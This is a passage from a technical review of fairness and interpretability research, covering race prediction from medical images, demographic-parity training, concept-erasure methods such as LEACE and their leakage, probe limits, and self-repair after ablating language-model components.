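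Richer records might reveal more, because only about 15% of these patients had a recorded language preference and the team could not use all the information in the files. Results can also differ for other kinds of data. Cheng and colleagues cite Gillis (2021), who found in *The input fallacy* that ordinary credit-pricing inputs in Boston mortgage data predicted race better than ZIP codes did. Deleting ZIP codes as the obvious proxy would therefore have left a better predictor of race in place.

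Uncertainty about race makes it harder for a model to discriminate by proxy, but it also makes such discrimination harder to detect. Many US lenders don't collect race, and federal law prohibits some of them from doing so. Regulators then have to infer it from names and addresses to check for discrimination.

### Searching an X-ray for race

An X-ray has no name or address column, and radiologists have generally believed that they can't tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that standard image-recognition models can, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry.

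They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On X-rays, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99, even when trained on one hospital's images and tested on another's. The models scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

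The X-ray model's AUC of 0.97 measures how well it ranks patients by likely race, not how often it classifies them correctly. Using only names and addresses, the health-record model had an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients but identified only 40% of them. Black patients were a small minority in that data, so the model often ranked them as more likely to be Black than most other patients were, yet still assigned "White" a higher probability. By AUC, X-rays are only somewhat more revealing than a name and address.

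Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find what the models were using. They tested whether recorded facts about the patients could predict race without the image, and whether altering the images would remove the signal. These are their main results for identifying Black patients:

| What the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
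| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Average brightness of the tissues | 0.50 |
| X-rays, after training with diseases equally distributed | 0.75 |

The researchers also filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Models still predicted race well with either kind of detail removed, until the filtering became extreme. They could still predict race from some images with only high frequencies left that were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

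Next, the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. Blacking out any single patch made little difference. A model given only one patch could usually identify race almost as well as a model given the whole image, although some patches contained little information about race. Similarly, any small part of a bicycle's frame can reveal the bicycle's colour in a photograph. A hospital that wanted to hide race by masking would have to mask nearly all of the image.

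Some changes to the X-rays did make race harder to predict. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80. Hiding the regions that had most influenced the model's prediction also lowered it, but never below 0.67. However, a blurred or partly hidden X-ray is also worse for diagnosing disease.

The evidence is too weak to support the claim in the study's abstract that the models' ability is not due to proxies. Ruling out the recorded body-mass index doesn't rule out everything related to it, because an X-ray also shows where a person carries fat and muscle, how large the chest is and much else that the records leave out. The bone test has a similar weakness, since the team removed the brightest parts of the image but could not check whether some bone remained. The score fell to 0.75 after the team equalised the diseases, which suggests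 that illness, or something that accompanies it, contributes to the signal. However, balancing a data set usually means discarding images, which could also lower the score.

Differences in how hospitals take the images are another possible source. The models remained accurate when the team trained them on images from one type of equipment or one hospital site, so differences between machines or sites can't explain most of the result. But exposure, positioning and image processing can vary between patients on the same machine, and these tests didn't control for that variation. Gichoya and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in the abstract, and accept that a combination of factors could be partly responsible.

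### Weaker results from heart ultrasound

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, obtained much lower scores for race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a model on videos of 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested it at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 and age to within about nine years, but its AUC for race was only 0.71 for Black patients, 0.66 for Asian patients and 0.63 for White patients.

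The researchers suspected that the model was relying on confounders, meaning other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. To test this, they built data sets in which sex correlated with race to varying degrees. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. A model trained to predict race could then detect sex instead, and its AUC approached 0.84. When they did the same with age, the AUC approached 0.85. When they reduced the confounding, the AUC for race fell as low as 0.53, close to guessing.

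This shows that a model can appear to recognise race when it is detecting something else. In the original data, illness is a better candidate for the main clue than sex. Balancing the sexes at Cedars-Sinai lowered the AUC for White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. A simple model given only a list of the patients' other diseases reached 0.62, about as good as the video model trained at the same hospital.

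Confounders explain less of the X-ray result. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of about 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more from the images. Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their heart ultrasound finding to other kinds of scan. Balancing a few known characteristics may be enough to remove race from heart ultrasound, but the X-ray researchers found no set of characteristics that would do the same for X-rays.

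None of these experiments shows that a diagnostic model uses race. Earlier studies had found that X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the ability to detect race contributes to these errors. That is plausible, but they trained their models to predict race and did not test what diagnostic models do with the information.

### Equal outcomes from a network that detects the group

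Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making medical-imaging models blind to race is unlikely to work. They recommended checking results by race and designing models to equalise results across races. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues examined what happens inside a neural network when developers try to equalise its decisions across groups.

They aimed for *demographic parity*, which requires a model to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. If h(X) is the decision and S is the group, the condition is:

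P(h(X) = 1 | S = 0) = P(h(X) = 1 | S = 1)

The training loss included a penalty based on the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. Raising the penalty's weight pushed the network harder towards equal outcomes. The network never received the protected attribute as an input, although the penalty used it.

The main experiment used face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". Lohaus and colleagues tested 72 pairs, each made up of a label to predict and an attribute to protect, and trained networks at 12 penalty weights for each pair. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the network's internal representation. The attribute tended to become easier to predict as the penalty increased in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict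 "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men are labelled attractive. A network could equalise its decisions by ignoring every feature related to gender, but it would lose less accuracy by raising men's scores or lowering women's, which requires telling men and women apart. Lipton and colleagues had already proved that the most accurate way to meet a parity target is to use a different cut-off for each group.

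Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did this openly. It had one output f(x) for the task and another, g(x), for the protected attribute, and they combined them into a single score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

By choosing a₁ and a₂, they could closely imitate the decisions of a network trained with the penalty. They could also approximately restore the original, unequal decisions by combining the penalised network's score with g(x). The penalty had therefore suppressed the group difference in the output without removing information about the group from the network.

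This may also be illegal in the United States. A 1991 amendment to civil rights law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to correct a disadvantage. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks trained for parity often do the equivalent, and that many uses of them are likely unlawful. They don't expect their conclusions to hold for methods that try to erase the attribute from the representation.

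### A partial defence of unawareness

Deleting the protected column can still be useful even if the model can infer its contents. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that other columns can encode group membership, but argue that leaving out the protected column can make decisions less unequal with little or no loss of accuracy.

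One reason is that a cut-off can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose that 55% of men and 45% of women in a dataset found a job, and that a model that knows only each person's sex correctly estimates their chances as 0.55 and 0.45. If an agency offers training to everyone with a score of at least 0.5, every man gets an offer and no woman does, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. Without the sex column, everyone gets the same score and the same decision.

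In this extreme example, deleting the column lowers the model's accuracy from 55% to 50% because there is no other useful column. Real data sets usually have others, so several models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate but treat groups quite differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Höltgen and Oliver report that, across several data sets, models without the protected attribute were almost as accurate as models with it and had smaller gaps between groups. They found the same for a real system that assigned unemployed people to job training.

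Their argument challenges a common defence of including such attributes. Austrian officials used gender in an algorithm for allocating job training and said that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. If another model is just as accurate without gender, accuracy is not a reason to include it. Similarly, under US law, a practice that disadvantages a group is harder to justify when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Höltgen and Oliver would therefore require anyone who wants to include a protected attribute to give a clear reason.

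## Gender and other concepts erased from a model's internal representations

A network can often infer race or sex from its other inputs, so researchers have also tried to remove such attributes from its internal vectors, which they call *concept erasure*. (The term also refers to stopping image generators from drawing a chosen subject.) An eraser changes every representation so that it no longer reveals the chosen property, while altering everything else as little as possible. Researchers usually check the result by training a probe to recover the property.

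### One direction for gender

A *word embedding* assigns each word a vector, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The difference between two vectors often corresponds to a relationship between the words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". The embedding was trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word.

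They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". The differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. If g is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product w·g measures how far a word vector w points along it. The method subtracts that component from every word that isn't gendered by definition, then rescales the result to length one:

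w′ = w − (w·g)g

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed that gender created links between neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was.

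Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that many words associated with the same gender stay close together after the gender direction is removed from a word embedding. Removing it hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. In the Google News embedding, the gender component of an occupation had an average size of 0.08. For two words with components of that size, the gender direction contributes about 0.006 to a similarity that can be as high as 1. "Nurse" therefore loses its link to "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

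Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male or female by their original position along the line from "she" to "he", leaving out words that are gendered by definition. In one test, they used a standard algorithm to sort the corrected vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters, without giving it the labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also ran both tests on a second embedding, by Zhao and colleagues, whose training method pushes gender into the last number of each vector so that users can drop it.

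| Test | Bolukbasi method: before | After | Zhao method: ordinary embedding | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The labels came from almost the same direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted, so the other directions were enough to predict roughly each word's original position along the deleted direction. Similarly, an employee's level was enough to restore the deleted pay band in the salary table.

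Both tests used the most stereotyped words, which are the easiest cases, but a broader test gave a similar result. The share of male or female words among a word's nearest neighbours correlated with the word's original gender score at 0.74 before the correction and 0.69 after it. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a CV-screening program could learn from these neighbours, though they didn't test one.

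*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example to show that erasure can fail even when the eraser finds exactly the right direction. In the example, "walk" appears only in the plural, "go" appears only in the singular, and "go" makes up 70% of uses. A model represents grammatical number on one axis and the choice of verb on another. Erasing the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb still reveals it. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well.

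Guerner and colleagues treat the verb as a spurious correlate and measure success as if the two axes were independent. This standard suits a researcher who wants to know where a model represents grammatical number, but it is wrong for someone trying to conceal gender, because an attacker can infer gender from any correlated feature.

### One direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, which removes more directions when one is not enough. The method first trains a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. It then removes the component of every vector that lies along the probe's weights. Every vector is now in the probe's *nullspace*, the set of vectors it scores as zero, so the probe is useless. A new probe trained on the changed vectors may still detect the concept,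 so the method repeats these steps until no linear probe beats guessing.

In GloVe, a widely used word embedding, a linear probe could at first separate male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of training a probe and removing the direction it found, accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Choosing directions this way worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-chosen differences such as "woman" minus "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

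In a more practical test, the team predicted people's professions from short online biographies, using 300 rounds to remove gender from the representations of BERT, a language model. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Their repeated rounds of removal do show redundancy, since a second probe that beats guessing must be using information that the first removal left behind. But the number of rounds isn't a count of separate encodings. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection gave about the same protection against linear probes as 35 rounds. Its method, Mean Projection, removes the direction between the two classes' average vectors.

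A two-number example shows why the counts can differ so much. Suppose that vectors in one class average (0, 0) and vectors in the other average (2, 1). Both numbers carry information about the class, so if the first probe relies only on the first number, removing its direction still leaves averages of 0 and 1 in the second, and another round is necessary. Removing the direction (2, 1) instead makes the averages equal in both numbers in a single step.

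The extra rounds may still have some effect. The 35 rounds did better than the single projection on a standard test of stereotyped associations between words, although they disturbed the rest of the embedding more.

### The exact condition for linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, establishes exactly when no linear probe can work. A linear predictor computes Ax + b from a representation x, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. It is *convex* if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers are both convex.

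A representation X *linearly guards* a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores X and always gives the same answer. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds if and only if every class has the same mean:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

Equal class means are sufficient to prevent a linear predictor from beating a constant one. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least as high as the loss from giving every member the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction at the class mean. When the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so always giving it does at least as well as the original predictor.

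Equal means are also necessary. If they differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

The condition leads to a formula for an eraser, so there is no need for repeated training. The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), replaces each x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
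| x | The representation to be changed |
| E[X] | The average of all the representations |
| Σ_XX | The covariance matrix of the representations, which records how their numbers vary together |
| Σ_XZ | The covariances between each number in the representation and each class label (1 for members of the class, 0 for everyone else) |
| W | The whitening matrix (Σ_XX^½)⁺, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction |
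| ⁺ | The pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even for matrices that don't have one |
| P | The orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions of the rescaled data that are correlated with the concept |

LEACE subtracts the average from a representation x, rescales the difference, keeps only the part correlated with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from x. For a concept with two classes, this removes at most one direction.

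Of all the maps of the form Ax + b that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE gives the smallest average squared distance between the old and new representations. This is true for ordinary distance and for any other distance based on an inner product, such as one that gives some coordinates more weight. The claim doesn't extend to non-linear maps, and a small average change doesn't guarantee that the useful information survives.

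Suppose s is 1 for one of two equally common classes and −1 for the other, and n is an unrelated quantity with mean 0 and variance 4. Each representation is (s + n, n). The class means differ only in the first number, so Mean Projection sets it to 0, giving (0, n) and an average squared change of 5. LEACE uses the second number to separate s from n in the first, and subtracts only s. The result is (n, n), with an average squared change of 1.

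### A concept that survives linear erasure

Equal means don't imply that the concept is gone. Consider four equally likely points:

| Point | Class | Product of the two numbers | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the points linearly guard the class and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But multiplying a point's two coordinates reveals its class every time, as in the earlier example of the exclusive-or of two coins.

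A linear rule can also do better than guessing here. Predicting class 1 whenever the first number minus the second is greater than 1 gets three of the four points right, while a constant answer gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. Suppose a predictor gives the score ½ + a(x₁ − x₂), where the correct scores are 0 and 1. Its average squared error is ¼ + 2a², which is lowest when a = 0, so the best such predictor gives every point the same score. A small positive a reduces the squared error at (1, −1) but increases it by more at (−1, 1). A count of mistakes goes up by only one for the wrong prediction at (−1, 1), however far off it is.

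Ravfogel and colleagues had defined a concept as linearly guarded when no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common class. The four points satisfy the definition used for LEACE but not this one.

Real representations also retain a lot of non-linear information. After the 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85% accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

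A linear guarantee can still be useful if the next step is linear, as the last layer of a classifier usually is. Ravfogel and colleagues put their eraser just before that layer and retrained only that layer. Erasing a concept earlier in a network is harder because later layers are non-linear and may reconstruct it, so Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They point to evidence that networks store features mostly in linear form, so non-linear erasure may be unnecessary for controlling what the network itself uses. That argument is reasonable for the network, but it doesn't apply to an outsider who has the vectors and can train any probe on them.

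### Non-linear erasers

To stop every possible probe, an eraser has to give each class the same distribution, not just the same mean. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to do this with LEOPARD, a method that projects representations onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make the classes as alike as possible. LEOPARD compares the classes using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that, in the form they use, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user decides how many dimensions to keep.

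Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use two small neural networks. An encoder turns the representation x into a code z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

where λ sets how strongly to penalise dependence. The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to include it. They proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, no other code that is independent of c retains more information about x. The proof assumes that everything else in x is unrelated to the concept, and training doesn't guarantee either perfect reconstruction or independence.

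Both teams tested their methods on BERT's representations of the online biographies. A good eraser lowers the accuracy of predicting gender to about 54%, the same as always guessing "male", and keeps the accuracy of predicting profession near its original 80%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
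| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

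FaRM, KRaM and Obliviator are earlier non-linear erasers by other researchers. Small differences between the two teams' results mean little, because the teams used different probes and Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method. But the 13-point advantage over the better version of Obliviator comes from one team's tests, which showed a similar pattern with three other language models.

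The better of the two LEOPARD settings discards 618 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, while LEACE needs to remove only one to equalise the means. LEOPARD can only discard whole dimensions, along with whatever else they contain, so 618 doesn't measure how widely BERT spreads gender. The encoder can separate gender from other content within a dimension, which probably explains why it keeps more information about professions.

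The ranking of methods also depends on the concept. In a collection of tweets, the task was to hide the writer's race, with dialect as a proxy. FaRM and KRaM lowered the accuracy of predicting race from 88% to 53.7%, while sentiment could still be predicted with 73.9% accuracy. LEOPARD lowered accuracy only to 57.2% for race and kept 70.2% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to its reliance on linear projections.

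Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the concept is related to the task. Most nurses are women, for instance, so a classifier can't identify nurses perfectly from a representation with no trace of gender.

### Leakage when the task label is known

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that even when gender can't be predicted across a whole data set, it could still be predictable within one profession, such as nursing. They therefore trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Ravfogel and colleagues later showed that this problem is often unavoidable with linear erasure.

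In their main example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals earlier treatment. The team used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone is a good clue to whether the patient has a tube.

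Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not there is a tube. The score would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the others. LEACE has to make those averages equal. It can do so and keep the score useful by lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. But then, among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score lower on average, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to help infer whether a patient has a tube.

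He and colleagues proved this in general for two-valued tasks and attributes. If the two are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task can't linearly guard the attribute both overall and among people with the same task label. They also proved a version for perfect erasure, in which a representation that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the task must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label.

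They propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. These are the AUCs for one model trained on chest X-rays:

| What the reader tries to detect | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
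| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

In the LEACE version, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help. A hospital could easily have missed this and judged that version safe, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. An attacker without the diagnosis also scored 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, so the images seemed to add nothing.

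Most of that leakage seems to be non-linear, since the linear attacker reached only 0.606. Some of the linear part comes from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and using it on another. When He and colleagues fitted it on the same images the hospital would release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.56 and 0.53 in the two diagnosis groups. The new variant lowered these scores to about 0.5. The leakage that their theorem makes unavoidable therefore does occur in this case, but it is small.

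The variant's main benefit is that it recovers about three quarters of the task accuracy that linear models lose under LEACE, but it hardly affects non-linear attackers. Another method, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. It made the leakage worse, raising the AUC of a neural network given the diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

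The chest X-ray result depends on one pair of attributes, and only 170 of the images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The celebrity photographs cover 85 pairs. Knowing the task label made much less difference for them, because the attributes in most pairs were only weakly related.

The proof for perfect erasure also applies to the encoder and decoder. If the code were completely independent of gender but still helped identify nurses, someone who knew whether each person was a nurse could learn something about gender from the code. Simai and colleagues' probes used only the code, so they would not have detected this.

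### What a failed probe shows

A probe tests whether information can be recovered, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. If the probe does recover the information, the result counts as evidence only if the probe was tested on new data.

After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser will score exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees this score, so it is not evidence that the information is gone. On new photographs, linear probes did slightly better than guessing, because the class means in a sample are never exactly those of the population.

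A test for remaining gender information can also miss it, depending on the classifier used. Gonen and Goldberg detected the gender information left in word vectors with a non-linear classifier, a radial-basis support vector machine. When Ravfogel and colleagues used the same type of classifier after their 35 rounds of removal, it did no better than guessing, but a small neural network was right 85% of the time on the same vectors.

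Simai and colleagues tried several kinds of probe for this reason. On the biographies, all of them scored within about three points of always guessing "male". On the tweets, in a version of the test where guessing is right 50% of the time, a four-layer neural network recovered race 52.9% of the time. A much simpler method, which gives each tweet the majority label of its nearest neighbours, reached 57.3%.

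They also ran a test that doesn't depend on training a classifier. It measures the dependence between the codes and the labels, then shuffles the labels many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. They repeated it on 20 separate samples of each size, for two tasks based on the tweets:

| Tweets per sample | Samples with dependence, mention task | Samples with dependence, sentiment task |
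|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the original BERT vectors, the test found dependence in every sample of every size. The eraser had therefore removed most, but not all, of the information about race, and an audit with only 1,000 tweets would have missed what remained.

A probe can also miss information that an attacker could recover with something the probe wasn't given, such as the task label or the eraser's formula. Simai and colleagues tested this with methods that shift a model's representations of toxic prompts towards those of harmless ones. After one of these methods, a new probe identified which prompts had been toxic with 71% accuracy, down from 87%. But the method is invertible, so it can't destroy information. When the researchers reversed it before training the probe, accuracy rose to 85%.

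## Model components switched off and compensated for by others

Concept erasure changes the vectors that pass through a network. Researchers can also switch off the part of the network that produces those vectors, which they call *ablation*. They replace that part's output, run the network again and measure how much the answer changes. Often it changes much less than they expected because of *self-repair*, in which the outputs of other parts change and make up for some of the loss.

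Researchers commonly replace a part's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the part's output on unrelated text. Zero ablation is the simplest but can be the most disruptive, because later parts may rely on the usual average.

### Direct and total effects

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer adds to the vector that represents each word. Its *attention heads* copy information from earlier words, and its feed-forward part processes each word's vector separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and converts it into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next word. A higher score makes the word more probable.

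Because the layers add their outputs together, a word's score is roughly a sum of contributions from individual parts. A part's *direct effect* is its own contribution to this sum. Its *total effect* is the fall in the score when someone ablates it and lets all the later parts respond. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Source of the correct word's score | Intact network | Head A switched off |
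|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Head C | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| All other parts | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| Change in rescaling | none | +0.2 |
| Total score | 10.0 | 9.1 |

If nothing else changed, switching off head A would lower the score by 2.0, its direct effect. The score falls by only 0.9, the total effect, and the difference of 1.1 is the repair. Head B adds 0.4 more than before, head C subtracts 0.5 less, and rescaling accounts for the other 0.2.

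The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the score directly but supply information that later heads need.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to the store and "John gave a drink to" someone, the right answer is Mary. The right name outscored the other by an average of 3.56, and the researchers traced most of the task to 26 heads. Three of these, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output.

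When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, supplied the name instead. Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers even before the ablation. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity.

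McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model, which had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled one layer at a time. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after they disabled an earlier one. They named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. When they disabled a middle attention layer, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost score.

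Only some of the compensation came from other attention layers taking over. Late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. This feed-forward compensation became more important deeper in the network. Compensation matched the disabled layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of it came from feed-forward layers.

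### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and averaged the results over a million words and word fragments from its training data. They calculated

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

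For head A in the invented example, this is −0.9 − (−2.0) = 1.1.

Many heads showed repair, but on average it restored only part of the loss. The amount varied enormously from word to word, from hardly any to more than the full loss, in which case the model predicted the word better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted how far the score would fall.

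Some of the repair comes from the final rescaling, called *normalisation*, which divides the last vector by a measure of its size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so ablating the head makes the vector smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the size before ablation and S′ the size afterwards, the result for a head with no later parts to respond to it is

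change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 1 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.3 − 1.02 = −0.72. The score therefore falls by 0.72 instead of 1, even though no other part has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if repair restores half of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

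The rest of the compensation comes from later heads and feed-forward layers, where a few neurons can account for much of it. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often lowered the correct word's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the head was ablated.

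### Counterweights

A neuron that subtracts less after an ablation raises the score without replacing anything the ablated head did. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described an attention head in GPT-2 small that works this way. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. In the sentences about Mary and John, it lowers the score of the right name. When the name movers are off, it has less to suppress, so the score recovers somewhat. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in the name task.

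Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much more of self-repair works like this. They say that what they call a *counterweight* already responds to the ablated part in the intact model, and ablation only reveals the connection. Earlier studies mostly compared a part switched on with the same part switched off, which can't distinguish a component that responds only when that part is ablated from one that always responds to it in proportion.

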